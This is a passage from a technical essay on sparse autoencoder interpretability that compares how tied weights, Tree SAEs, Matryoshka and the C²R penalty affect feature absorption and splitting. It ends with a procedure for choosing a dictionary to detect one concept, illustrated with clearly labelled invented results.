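Tying also doesn't prevent absorption in a Top-K autoencoder. Suppose only one latent can be active, and the tied directions are f₁ and (f₁ + f₂)/√2. When the parent occurs alone, the latents' values are 1 and 0.71, so the first is active. When both concepts occur, the values are 1 and 1.41, so the second is active. The active latent reconstructs the input perfectly in both cases, but the parent latent never fires when the child is present. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar in a real Top-K autoencoder, where the parent's value was usually positive but too low to be among the K largest.

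Matching Pursuit also uses the same directions to choose latents and to reconstruct, and it can absorb in the same way. In Cao and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 Small, it had more absorption and splitting than Top-K. This is only indirect evidence about ordinary tied autoencoders because Matching Pursuit, unlike them, chooses latents one after another.

The case for tied weights comes from toy models with a sparsity penalty. In a real model, tying could lower precision because it would stop the encoder weights of similar latents from pointing in more distinct directions, which Bricken and colleagues observed them doing when the weights were not tied.

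### Building the hierarchy into the autoencoder

Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE arranges latents in layers, and each latent below the top layer can have a parent in an earlier layer. If the parent is inactive, the autoencoder sets the child's value to zero. The training loss adds up the reconstruction errors after each layer, much as in a Matryoshka autoencoder. Training periodically reassigns children that have stopped firing to other parents, favouring parents that are active on many inputs with large errors.

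By construction, a parent fires every time one of its assigned children does, so it would score perfectly on a simple test of how often the parent fires when the child does. But Cao and colleagues show that unrelated latents can also pass this test. One latent in a Tree SAE responds to words about time, such as "today" and "morning". Under the test, a latent that fires on "Republican" and "Democrat" also counted as its child, because the time latent was weakly active on those words. Another latent, which had no clear meaning and fired on 20% of all tokens, counted as the parent of many unrelated latents.

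The researchers therefore add a condition on directions. They train a linear probe to detect when the child latent fires, then measure how closely the probe's direction p matches the decoder directions of both latents:

$$\min(p \cdot v_{\text{child}},\; p \cdot v_{\text{parent}}).$$

The score was high for two real children of the time latent and much lower for the political latent. Tree SAEs had more pairs that met both conditions than the other designs did, though some of their assigned pairs failed.

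The condition can favour hedging. In the two-feature example, a probe that separates examples with the child from examples with only the parent points mainly along f₂, so a parent latent with some f₂ mixed in would score higher than a clean one. A good score shows that the two latents are related, but not that the parent latent is clean.

On GPT-2 Small, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka autoencoders, and better reconstruction than either Matryoshka or Top-K autoencoders. Their main new problem was that many latents never fire, which the researchers attribute to the rigid structure.

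The low absorption score also needs a check on recall. If the parent misses a text, its children cannot fire on it. A case that would have counted as absorption can then become a miss by both parent and child, which lowers the absorption score without improving the parent latent. Training discourages this because the reconstruction gets worse, but only measuring recall on each subtype would show whether it happens.

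Consistent firing also doesn't guarantee a sensible hierarchy. In the built-in hierarchy that Grandien and colleagues tested, child features were often no more specific than their parents.

### Penalizing inconsistent latents

The method in *C²R*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, keeps the ordinary autoencoder and adds a term to its loss. The sparsity penalty looks at each input separately, so it doesn't matter whether one latent handles all instances of a concept or two latents handle half each. Jin and colleagues compare latents over a whole batch of inputs. Let Z_i be the list of latent i's values over the batch, and let j be the latent whose decoder direction is most similar to that of latent i. The added term is

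$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \rho_i^2 \left( \lVert Z_i \rVert + \lVert Z_j \rVert \right),$$

where ρ_i is the cosine similarity of the two directions, or zero if it is negative.

Suppose a concept occurs on 100 inputs with strength 1. If one latent covers all of them, the length of its list is √100, or 10. If two latents cover 50 each, their lengths add up to 2√50, or about 14.1. An ordinary sum of latent values would be 100 in both cases. The new term therefore penalizes splitting, while ρ² prevents the penalty from applying to latents whose directions are unrelated.

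The effect on absorption is less simple. Take 1,000 inputs at the earlier frequencies, so that 200 contain the parent alone and 50 contain both concepts. The lengths add up to 22.9 with no absorption and 24.1 with full absorption. But they are lowest, at 22.4, for partial absorption with δ at 1/3. In general, the lengths reduce absorption only while

$$\delta > \frac{1}{\sqrt{A/B} + 1},$$

where A is the sum of the parent's squared strengths on inputs without the child, and B is the sum of the child's squared strengths. Jin and colleagues found that their version of this condition held for 88.1% of 4,555 absorption pairs. The median ratio A/B was about 82, which gives a limit of 0.10. The lengths alone would thus remove most of the absorption in a typical pair but leave some. The factor ρ² supplies further pressure, since it reaches zero only when the two directions are perpendicular.

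On Gemma-2-2B, adding the term to a BatchTopK autoencoder reduced absorption and splitting without worsening reconstruction. It also did better than OrtSAE, which directly penalizes similar decoder directions. The researchers chose the largest weight that didn't worsen reconstruction, which began to worsen at twice that weight. Applying the penalty to all pairs of latents, or removing the similarity factor, reduced absorption further but clearly worsened reconstruction.

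It isn't clear whether *C²R* or Matryoshka absorbs less. Matryoshka has lower absorption in the main comparison, but the paper reports that *C²R* has the lowest absorption in five repeated runs.

Some of the other reported benefits are weak evidence of improvement. Similarity between decoder directions fell, but the added term penalizes that similarity almost directly. Jin and colleagues also report better scores than most of the other designs on SCR and TPP, the two benchmarks that the audit recommends dropping. Automated interpretability did not change significantly, but the test used only 128 latents per autoencoder. If most of the noise comes from the choice of latents, the audit's threshold of 0.016 for 1,000 latents would be about 0.04 for 128, so a small decline could go unnoticed.

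The likely new error is forcing apart latents that should be similar. In the earlier model of fruit, "apple" and "pear" share a parent direction and have a cosine similarity of 0.8 when α is 0.5. The penalty would penalize that similarity even if both latents were correct. Jin and colleagues acknowledge a related risk for distinct features with moderately similar directions.

### Which improvements hold up

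The evidence for these designs differs in how often the researchers repeated the tests and which concepts they used.

| Design | Evidence of better latents | Repetition | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Best F1 and direction match on *SynthSAEBench* | Five seeds at each L0 | Synthetic features |
| Matryoshka | Less absorption and splitting on two language models | Four L0 levels on each model | First letters |
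| Tied weights | No absorption under some conditions | Mathematical derivation | Two toy features |
| Tree SAE | Absorption and splitting close to Matryoshka | Four L0 levels | First letters |
| C²R | Less absorption than BatchTopK | Five seeds at one L0 | First letters |

The synthetic result for Matryoshka is the most secure, because the spread between seeds was too small to see for most designs. With five seeds, C²R's gain over BatchTopK is also unlikely to be due to chance, and Jin and colleagues report reductions on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B as well. The main evidence for Tree SAEs is that they beat Top-K at all four L0 levels. If the two designs were equally good and the errors independent, this would still happen one time in 16.

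All the gains on language models are on SAEBench's absorption and splitting scores, which use the first-letter task. A dictionary that does better on first letters may not have a better mathematics latent. The synthetic results cover far more features, but they don't show which design suits a particular concept in a language model.

### Choosing a dictionary for one concept

For a single concept, the researcher can compare dictionaries directly on the labelled test set instead of relying on general rankings. A comparison for mathematics could go as follows.

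1. Decide what the feature is for, and write down the lowest acceptable recall on any subtype and the highest acceptable false-positive rate.
2. Collect dictionaries for the same layer with at least three widths and three L0 values. Public collections such as Gemma Scope cover many settings. Training is also feasible for small models: Chanin's shorter runs on Gemma-2-2B, with 32,768 latents and 300 million tokens, took about three hours each on one H100 processor. Nine settings with three seeds each would take about 81 hours at that rate.
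3. In each dictionary, choose the best latent and its threshold on the selection texts. Latent 500 in one dictionary has no connection with latent 500 in another, so this step starts afresh every time. If groups of latents are allowed, the maximum size should be the same for all dictionaries.
4. Score every choice on the same held-out texts, with recall for each subtype and false positives for each group of near-misses. Score a linear probe on those texts too.
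5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each training seed, and report every result or at least the average and range. If a public collection has only one dictionary per setting, repeat with different selection texts instead, and state that the variation between training runs is unknown.
6. Test the winner on new texts. The best of several dictionaries is partly lucky. If nine equally good ones have scores with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest will be about 0.03 too high on average.

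The following invented results show three of the settings, with three seeds each.

| Width and L0 | F1 by seed | Average F1 | Recall on statistics by seed | Average recall on statistics | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000, L0 40 | 0.85, 0.83, 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.40, 0.46, 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 65,000, L0 40 | 0.84, 0.88, 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.10, 0.62, 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| 65,000, L0 100 | 0.87, 0.86, 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.78, 0.74, 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.18 |

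The third setting's average F1 is 0.02 higher than the first's. The pooled standard deviation of their F1 scores is about 0.016, so with three seeds the smallest reliable difference is 2.27 × 0.016, or about 0.036. The 0.02 difference could easily be due to chance. The third setting's recall on statistics is 0.36 higher than the first's, which exceeds the smallest reliable difference for that score, about 0.09.

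The second setting shows why one seed is not enough. Someone who trained only with the second seed would report the highest F1 for that seed and a recall of 0.62 on statistics, without seeing that the latent from the first seed nearly always misses statistics. Absorption is most likely in a wide dictionary with a low L0, so the researcher should check whether a narrower latent fires on the missed texts. If one does in every run, the two latents together may be more stable than either alone.

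The third setting would suit a monitor that must not miss statistics, if someone can review nearly twice as many false alarms. The first may be better for a study that needs clean examples of mathematics. If neither setting meets the limits from step 1 but the linear probe does, the researcher should use the probe as the detector.
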